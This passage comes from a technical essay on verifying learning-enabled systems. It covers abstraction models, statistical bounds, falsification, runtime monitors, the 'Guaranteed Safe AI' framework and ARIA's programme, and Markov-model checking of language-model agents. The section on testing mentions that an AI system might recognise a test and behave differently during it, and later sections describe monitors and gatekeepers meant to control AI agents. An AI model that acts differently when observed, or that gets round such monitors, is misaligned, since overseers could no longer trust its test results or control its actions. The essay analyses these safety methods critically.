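Lützow and colleagues, who fit disturbance ranges to recorded runs, distinguish three versions of the test. The weakest checks that each measured output lies in the model's range for that moment. A stricter version checks that a single run of the model can reproduce the whole sequence of outputs, and the strictest also compares the internal state at each step. Suppose that in a model, a pendulum's angle is either +1 degree at two successive moments or −1 degree at both. A recorded run with +1 and then −1 passes the weakest version because each value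 is possible at its moment, but it fails the stricter ones because no single run of the model produces that sequence.

In experiments with a simulated pendulum, each model was fitted to 200 runs and checked on new ones. Models fitted to pass the weakest test passed it on 99% of new runs but reproduced none of them as whole sequences, while models fitted to whole sequences reproduced 98%. The weakest test is enough for a property such as "the angle never exceeds 30 degrees", but not for one about the order of events, such as "the car brakes after every warning".

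### Comparing a verified bound with simulated runs

If the model contains probabilities, the engineer can also compare the model checker's bound with the success rate in simulation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* does this for a simulated agent that starts in one corner of a 12-by-12-unit field. The agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without touching the barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. It knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position is noisy. The team divided the field into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each.

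Model checking gave lower bounds on the agent's probability of success of 0.69 from the corner and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5). In simulation, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs, which gives a 99% confidence interval of 0.9947 to 1. The model also passed the inclusion test, covering all the recorded trajectories. However, it allows roughly five times as many transitions as the team observed, since the transitions shared by the model and the recordings make up only about 0.2 of all transitions in either.

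If the model is conservative, the measured rate should be above the bound. Here it is 31 percentage points above, so the comparison would not reveal an error that made the bound a few points too favourable. For this starting point and noise level, the 1,000 runs are better evidence of safety than the bound is.

The published bounds are also inconsistent. The main results give 0.6909, the comparison with other environments gives 0.5837, and a test of different tile sizes gives 0.9998 for the same tile size. In that last test, the bound rose from 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide to 0.695 with tiles 0.75 wide, so it depends heavily on tile size, which has nothing to do with the agent's safety. The reported noise variance is inconsistent too, at 0.5 for the training environment and 0.5 to 4 for a validation environment with supposedly identical parameters.

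A few hundred simulated runs cannot confirm that failure is extremely unlikely. Suppose the model checker gives a failure probability of at most one in a million, and 500 simulated runs show no failure. The runs support only an upper limit of 0.6%, which is 6,000 times higher. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would pass the same test 61% of the time. But a single failure would be strong evidence against the model checker's bound, because if the bound were correct, the probability of any failure in 500 runs would be at most 1 in 2,000.

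Agreement in simulation also supports the model only under the simulated conditions. If the simulations never include an overturned lorry, neither the model nor the comparison will show how the network reacts to one.

### Scoring a new environment

The same team wanted to know whether an old model still holds in a new environment. They treat this as a Bayesian question, which means that they start with a belief about the new environment's probabilities and update it with data:

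1. Before seeing any data, assume that all possible sets of probabilities for the estimates in a tile are equally plausible.
2. Record runs in the new environment, count how often each estimate occurred in each tile, and add 1 to every count. The results define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Draw many sets from this distribution. The share that fits inside all the old intervals for the tile is the tile's validity score.
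4. Take the median of the scores over all tiles.

In an illustration with 11 possible error levels, one tile has counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7 for four levels and 0 for the other seven. Adding 1 to every count gives 4, 8, 12 and 8 for the four levels and 1 for each of the others. If 70% of the sets drawn from the resulting distribution fit inside the old intervals, the tile's score is 0.7.

To create new environments for the waypoint task, the team added a constant error to the agent's estimates. They tested four datasets from the original environment and ten from shifted ones, each with 1,000 runs. These are the original results and four of the shifted ones:

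| Constant error | Success rate | Validity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.55 | 28.9% | 0 |
| 2.70 | 17.6% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The other six shifted environments also scored 0, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly. A median of 0 is strong evidence that the old model no longer fits, because in about half the tiles or more, almost none of the sampled probabilities lay inside the old intervals.

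But these shifts were easy to detect. The team counted an environment as shifted only if the confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely below the model's bound of 0.5837. Results were unclear for errors between 0 and 2.45, so the team excluded them. Even the smallest remaining error is larger than the goal's 2-unit radius and halves the success rate. An engineer with the same 1,000 runs would have noticed the problem by counting failures. She would need the score to detect smaller changes, but the experiment doesn't show how well it does so.

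A high score is also much weaker evidence than it appears. The safety theorem for the new environment requires that environment's probabilities to lie inside the intervals in every tile, but the median score describes only a typical tile. Of the 576 tiles, 287 could score 0 and the median could still be 0.7. The team chose the median because some tiles have so little new data that they score low even when nothing has changed.

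Neither the reported median score nor the lowest score can serve as the confidence level in the theorem. The method gives each tile its own separate belief, so the probability that all 576 tiles fit is the product of their scores. If every tile scored 0.7, that product would be 0.7⁵⁷⁶, which is less than 10⁻⁸⁹. For a 95% probability that all tiles fit, each would have to score about 0.99991. This is stricter than safety requires, because many tiles hardly affect the agent's chance of success. The team suggests concentrating future validation on the tiles that matter most.

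The original intervals have a related gap because their error allowance of 0.05 applies to each tile separately. With 576 tiles, an average of up to 29 could have a false interval. Dividing the allowance among the tiles as well would fix this, but in the paper's mountain-car model it would raise the upper limit on the probability of an error level that never occurred in the data, from 5.9% to 12.2%.

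A stricter confidence setting widens the intervals, which raises the validity score but lowers the safety bound. An engineer can therefore improve the score by making the model less precise.

In the second case study, a network estimates the position of the mountain car from a noisy image, and the car has 200 steps to reach the goal. The team reports a success probability of at least 0.9991 from two states. In one, the car is at position 0.2 and moving at its top speed of 0.07 per step, so the goal at 0.45 is about four steps away. The bound covers the end of the climb but not the harder part, building up momentum. The team computed validity scores for this task from 50 runs in the original environment but reports none for a changed environment. The team names scalability as the main limitation, since coarse tiles make the model too pessimistic and fine ones make it too large.

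### Searching for a failure

Random test runs rarely reach the situations in which a good system fails, so falsification looks for them deliberately. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey, describes it as a search that minimises robustness, which measures how far a run is from violating the requirement and is negative if the run has violated it.

For the braking car, robustness could be the smallest distance to the obstacle minus 5 metres. If the car starts 42 metres away and detects the obstacle immediately, it stops 37 metres away, which gives a robustness of 32. One missed detection lowers this to 22, two to 12 and three to 2, and a fourth makes it negative. The search can first find lighting that causes one miss, then vary it until it causes a second, and so on. The search may find a crash after a few hundred simulations even if random testing would need millions.

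A failure found this way proves that the simulated system can fail and shows the engineer what to repair. If the search finds nothing, she can't use the 3/n rule, because the search chose each run based on earlier ones instead of drawing it from normal operation. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that falsification finds counterexamples but gives no probabilistic guarantee.

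The search can also run on a learned model, which is useful when experiments are expensive. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a neural network to experimental data, converts it into explicit equations and computes inputs that make those equations violate the requirement. The equations may be wrong, so the engineer has to try these inputs on the real system. Errors in the equations can also cause the search to miss failures that the real system has.

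### Data that refute a model

Some models' errors show up only across several measurements, because noise could explain each one alone. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020) developed a test for such cases in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*. The test uses old samples, a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise to build upper and lower limits on the unknown dynamics. It then searches for noise values within the bound that would make a new run fit those limits. If there are none, the run refutes the model.

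Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the system moves from state 3 to state 5 in one noise-free sample. From state 3.5 it must then move to a state between 4 and 6, so an observed move to 6.4 refutes the model. If the closest sample had instead been a move from state 1, also to state 5, the allowed range would have been 0 to 10, and the move to 6.4 would have passed the test.

Jin and colleagues tried the method on three simulated vehicles. They built a model from data in which the vehicles steered towards the centre of their group, then tested the model with 20 runs in which the vehicles steered away from the centre. With the smallest datasets, none of the 20 runs refuted the wrong model. More runs refuted it as the datasets grew. A pass can therefore mean the model is right or too vague for the test to refute, and Jin and colleagues say the test is "inapplicable for model validation".

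A refutation shows that the combination of old data, noise bound and Lipschitz constant doesn't fit the new run, but not which part doesn't fit. If the engineer's estimate of the constant from data is too low, she may reject a system that hasn't changed.

### Checking assumptions during operation

All these tests happen before the system is used. A run-time monitor, like the guard in the TaxiNet study, checks the system while it operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes monitors as a way to make "selected verification obligations operationally observable".

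The word "selected" matters because a system can check only what it can observe. The braking car can check whether its deceleration is within the model's range, whether an image is darker than any in the test set, and whether an obstacle detected at 40 metres is no longer detected at 30. But if the network never detects the obstacle, the car's records look like those from an empty road. A warning in the last 10 metres may also come too late for the car to stop safely.

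A monitor can estimate the current risk from everything it has observed instead of checking a single condition. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.1, and the network detects nothing. If the network's miss rate is 0.1 and it never gives a false alarm, the probability of an obstacle falls to 1.1%. If the miss rate is 0.3, the probability falls only to 3.2%. When the miss rate is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.3, the monitor should report 3.2%.

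Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, built monitors on this principle. They used interval hidden Markov models, which give each transition probability only as an interval. The monitor receives observations instead of the true state and reports the highest risk that the intervals allow. The researchers compared it with monitors that use single estimated probabilities and with an ideal monitor that uses the true probabilities.

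On a benchmark in which one robot observes another's position, the single-estimate monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences, mostly by small amounts. The interval monitor almost always overestimated the risk. But on a benchmark designed to contain rarely visited states, the single-estimate monitor rated some very dangerous sequences as low-risk because it had learned their probabilities from very few samples.

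The interval monitor did worse when the team withheld some of the system's variables. In a version of snakes and ladders, it too underestimated the risk of some sequences. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every monitor was far from the ideal one, and the run on a model with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours. The extra caution also slows the monitor. On one of the robot benchmarks, a risk estimate took 20 milliseconds instead of 1.8.

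Skurka and colleagues prove that the interval monitor never reports less risk than the ideal one if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. Their learning method ensures that they do only as the number of samples tends to infinity, and it gives no confidence level for a finite dataset. It also requires a list of the possible transitions, which they derive from knowledge such as the laws of motion. So a monitor built from data has the same gaps as a perception model built that way.

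### Whether the abstract model is worth keeping

If so much depends on tests anyway, the engineer might do better to seek a purely statistical guarantee. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe that "existing works cannot actually achieve provable guarantees". They argue that nobody can list everything an open environment may contain, that a network has no specification to prove it correct against, and that its failures are too easy to find for anyone to hope it has none. They add that verification tools can handle only small networks, and that tests designed to activate as many neurons as possible correlate weakly with finding faults.

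The objection about size is weaker now than it was in 2023, when it was based on a limit of about 10,000 hidden neurons for one important group of methods. A network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters. The objection about the environment still stands because it doesn't concern the network.

Bensalem and colleagues therefore aim for a statement of the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error is at most ε", and propose two steps. The first is to analyse and test the whole system in simulation to find out which perception errors matter. The second is to analyse the network itself and establish a bound on its error. A formal method should then link that bound to the requirements of the whole system.

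The network alone is not expected to yield a useful bound, so it is paired with a run-time monitor. The monitor sorts recorded examples into groups by the network's internal values and encloses the groups in boxes, some containing correct decisions and others wrong ones. In operation, it accepts a decision that falls into a box of correct decisions and rejects one that falls into a box of wrong ones. A monitor that rejected every decision would make the system completely safe, but the system would then be of no use.

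The guarantee has two parts. For each box, the engineer bounds the probability that the monitor misjudges a decision that falls into it. She also bounds how often the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs to a confirmed box. If 500 fresh examples in a good box are all correct, for instance, the error rate there is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence. The examples have to be fresh because the engineer drew the box around the old ones. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work. For a single input, the union bound would be a simple way to do this. A guarantee for a whole drive is harder, since one decision affects which images come next.

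They concede that this guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never happen, which they consider infeasible. But extending an error bound from the network to the whole system requires some model of how the parts interact. They also say that a single error rate for the network is enough only if its failures don't correlate with failures elsewhere in the system. So their approach needs much of what an abstract model provides and has the same difficulty with dependent errors.

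Vin and colleagues make a practical case for keeping the structure. Their main example is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a neural network. The radar's makers guarantee its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's makers guarantee its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three distance estimates. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser estimates are within the permitted error, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports.

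The engineer can prove this part and use all her test runs on the remaining conditions. Suppose those conditions make up 40% of driving and 1,000 runs under them show no failure. The failure rate under those conditions is then at most 0.3%, so the overall rate is at most 0.4 × 0.3% = 0.12%. If she had spread the same 1,000 runs over all conditions, she could only have claimed 0.3%. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than whole-system testing with the same amount of computing, both for this system and for a drone. The guarantees assume that the sensor makers are right and that the program describing the traffic and weather matches real driving.

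When the developers retrain the camera's network, they have to repeat only the tests that involve it, whereas a change to any part invalidates a test of the complete system. An abstract model also lets them reuse data for new questions. If a regulator raises the minimum distance from 5 to 6 metres, the model checker can recompute the bound from the same table of miss rates.

A model can also guide testing. Skurka and colleagues collected more samples wherever the highest and lowest risks allowed by their intervals were far apart. On one benchmark, they obtained an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. On another, the targeted sampling made little difference.

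An abstract model can also make assumptions visible, but only if the engineer states what connects it to the real system, and engineers often don't. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. They found that researchers rarely state assumptions in a precise and testable form, that assumptions about sensing and perception are often incomplete, and that those about neural networks are seldom explicit. The survey includes 25 papers on run-time assurance, where this matters because a monitor cannot check an unstated assumption.

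## Learned world models in proposals for provably safe AI

The systems discussed so far do one task, such as braking or landing. Some researchers want to prove general AI systems safe in a similar way, including systems more capable than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
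- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. This world model is an abstract model, and the concrete system is the AI system and everything it can affect.

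The strongest guarantee would be a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. A weaker one would be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one would be an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time grows. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world may be easier to model than the AI system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well.

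They consider testing insufficient, partly because an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The test runs would then not be a sample of its normal operation, so the 3/n rule would not apply.

### Grades of world model

The framework grades world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | What connects it to the real world |
|---|---|---|
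| 0 | None | Assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | The training data |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | The data, and a check that it gives enough weight to models written by people |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated | A full audit by human experts |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena | A proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
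| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No connection needed |

"Sound abstraction" has the same meaning here as for the braking car, with the laws of physics in place of the car's equations.

A proof carries over to the real world only if the world model is conservative, even where that isn't feasible. The framework's definition requires the model to include all relevant effects, but to over-approximate them conservatively only "if feasible". At Levels 1 to 3, nothing in the construction ensures that the model is conservative. An expert who audits the model can find a missing effect but can't show that none is missing.

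Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers separately from world models, on a scale from 0 to 10. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, but if the world model is a Level 1 simulator, that limit applies only to the simulator. Akinwande and colleagues' proof about generated camera images has the same restriction.

Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write a Level 4 or 5 model by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable, as for some aircraft controllers. They expect the model may have to be learned for systems that deal with human users, the economy or ecosystems. The most general AI systems would therefore depend most on learned models.

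### The case against

The critics mainly argue that we lack the knowledge to build an adequate model, not that proofs are hard to find. Showing that a model of the human body allows everything a real body can do would require complete rules for its chemistry and biology. Predicting what a particular body will do would also require accurate data about that body. Neither the rules nor the data exist today, and a proof about an incomplete model does not cover what the model leaves out.

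In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker compares the biology that such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He estimates that about 40 percent of RNA is "just unknown" and mentions recently discovered gut RNA whose function nobody understands. AI may shorten the thousand years considerably, but a proof can't use biology that is still unknown when the proof is written.

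Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect model of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics.

Proponents of provably safe AI argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. Proponents also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But causing harm and verifying safety require different kinds of accuracy. To cause harm, an AI system needs one plan that will probably work, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves, including harm through rare side effects that neither the AI system nor the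 world model predicts.

For human behaviour, they suggest listing the actions each person might take and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. An interval MDP treats unknown probabilities the same way. The set of actions is hard to choose. If it is too small, the model isn't conservative, but if it includes every possible misuse of the system's advice, almost no advice will pass verification.

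### Models that carry their own uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to include uncertainty in the world model. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to many candidate theories. Where nobody can justify such probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the world model can allow a range of possibilities.

The Bayesian version has difficulty with behaviour that never appears in the data. Of the two warehouse robots described earlier, one never crashes and the other crashes with probability one in a million at each step. If an engineer initially thinks she is equally likely to have either robot, 10,000 steps without a crash lower the probability that she has the crashing one only from 50% to 49.75%. If she had ruled that robot out from the start, the same data would leave its probability at zero. Her answer therefore depends almost entirely on her initial belief.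 More computing time brings the result closer to the exact Bayesian answer, but it doesn't correct that belief.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate how model uncertainty would enter the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. As with the intervals for perception errors, the limit on ε must hold whatever happened in earlier steps. The footnote assumes that the value of ε is justified, but justifying it for a learned model is the original problem.

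### Narrow tasks

Another reply is to start with tasks that need only a simple world model. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, chips that work only in a permitted location, and DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain pathogens.

The synthesiser avoids the problem of missing biology if "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences. The machine then only has to compare each order with the list, and an engineer can prove that its software does this correctly without knowing what any sequence does in the body. But the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. The more ambitious screening system described earlier would have to recognise those, so it would need the missing biology. The narrow task is easier to verify because the property is weaker, though a machine that reliably refuses known pathogens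 would still be very useful.

Even a proof about software depends on physical assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose building sensors, memory and processors with their own physics-based proofs, and combining these into larger systems.

### A monitor with a safe fallback

The framework also allows for a run-time monitor that disables the AI system when observations contradict the world model. A self-driving car can't simply switch off in traffic, so it needs a backup controller to bring it to a safe state. In the paper's example, the backup must meet a smaller safety specification under weaker assumptions about its surroundings. If the monitor always switches to the backup in time, safety depends only on those weaker assumptions, which are more likely to be true.

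This arrangement fails when harm is delayed. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug that damages the liver after six months, and the world model doesn't include this effect. Every observation agrees with the model until patients fall ill, and no backup can undo the treatment. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again. This reduces the number of steps n in the formula, but in the drug example it keeps the damage small only if the approval covers very few patients.

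The fallback works best where errors show up quickly and a safe state exists. That is true of a warehouse robot that can stop, but often not of medical advice.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in 2027. It originally aimed to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

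In November 2025 the programme dropped plans to fund a dedicated team for machine-learning research. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected general AI models to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved £18 million from this strand to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second funding call for applications involving physical systems and made cybersecurity the main field of application. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

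Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which is where the critics also see the problem.

The programme has so far produced mainly foundations for verified world models. ARIA funds theorists at several universities, including Manchester and Kent, to develop a common language for models that mix software, physical processes, chance and Knightian uncertainty. A project on drug supply chains, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. Neither ARIA's programme page nor Ammann's thesis reports a finished model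 of a physical system with a proof that it is conservative. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for "consistency" instead of "correctness", although a consistent model can still omit something that happens in the real world.

Modelling is much easier in cybersecurity, because source code determines what a program can do. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

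### Markov models of language-model agents

Other researchers model the AI system's own behaviour instead of the whole world. They study agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as editing a file or running a test. They record these actions, estimate a Markov model from them and run a model checker on the result.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) demonstrated the idea on an agent that repairs software. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of states. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a learned model to warn household agents before they do something dangerous.

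| Study | How the states are chosen | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koohestani | By the developer | Actions logged while the agent runs | None for paths not observed |
| Koohestani and colleagues | By a decision tree learned from logs | 1,000 runs of randomised file operations | No confidence level |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues | From the conditions in a safety rule | 30 runs per household task | Error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, but only with far more runs |

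The decision tree in *TriCEGAR* splits the recorded situations by whichever question best predicts the agent's next action, such as "has it written any files yet?" This can merge situations that differ in danger. An agent may call the same tool to delete a temporary file and to delete a customer database, and separating the two doesn't improve the prediction if the next action is the same. Koohestani and colleagues plan to split such states using counterexamples, but haven't built that part yet. They use observed frequencies as transition probabilities and leave out transitions they never observed.

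Their model checker computes the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure over all choices of tools. Both numbers describe the best case. If one tool leads to failure with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.5, the lowest failure probability is 0.01, even if the agent always picks the worse tool. A high minimum failure probability is a valid reason for alarm within the model, but a low one doesn't show that the agent is safe, which would require computing the highest probability of failure.

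Wang, Wei and colleagues start from the safety rule instead. For example, a rule that forbids an agent to leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on yields three yes-or-no conditions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state. An expert rules out impossible transitions, and the method adds 1 to the count of every other transition so that none of these has a probability of zero.

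Add-one smoothing keeps unseen transitions between known states in the model, but it can underestimate their probabilities. If a state has four possible successors and one of them never occurs in 200 visits, its estimated probability is 1/204, or about 0.5%, while the 95% upper limit is 1.5%.

The stated guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the safety probability computed from the model is within 0.1 of the true one. For the household tasks, this would require between 530 and 100,000 runs per task. Wang, Wei and colleagues used 30 and say that this is too few to certify their models. Even with enough runs, the true probability could be 0.8 when the computed one is 0.9.

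The guarantee also assumes that the current state alone determines what is likely to happen next. This is doubtful for a language model, which bases its choices on the conversation so far. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of states. The proof also assumes that the learned model has the same states as the true one, but the algorithm as printed includes only states that occurred in the data, so it can miss a dangerous state that the agent has never reached.

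The method reduced unsafe behaviour when used as a warning system. Without it, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions whenever predicted safety fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. These results are experimental and don't depend on the guarantee. The warnings also change the agent's later behaviour, but the Markov model still describes the agent without warnings.

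*ATLAS* (2026) automates more of the abstraction by having a language model group similar actions and observations into categories. The grouping is then itself a learned component, and a mistake in it could put a dangerous action in a harmless category.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, avoid one of these assumptions. They check agents against written security policies using detectors, such as ones for personal data, that sometimes fail. Their method bounds the probability of a violation no matter how the detectors' errors depend on each other. The bound is valid only if the detectors' assumed error rates, which have to come from data, also hold in the agent's own work.
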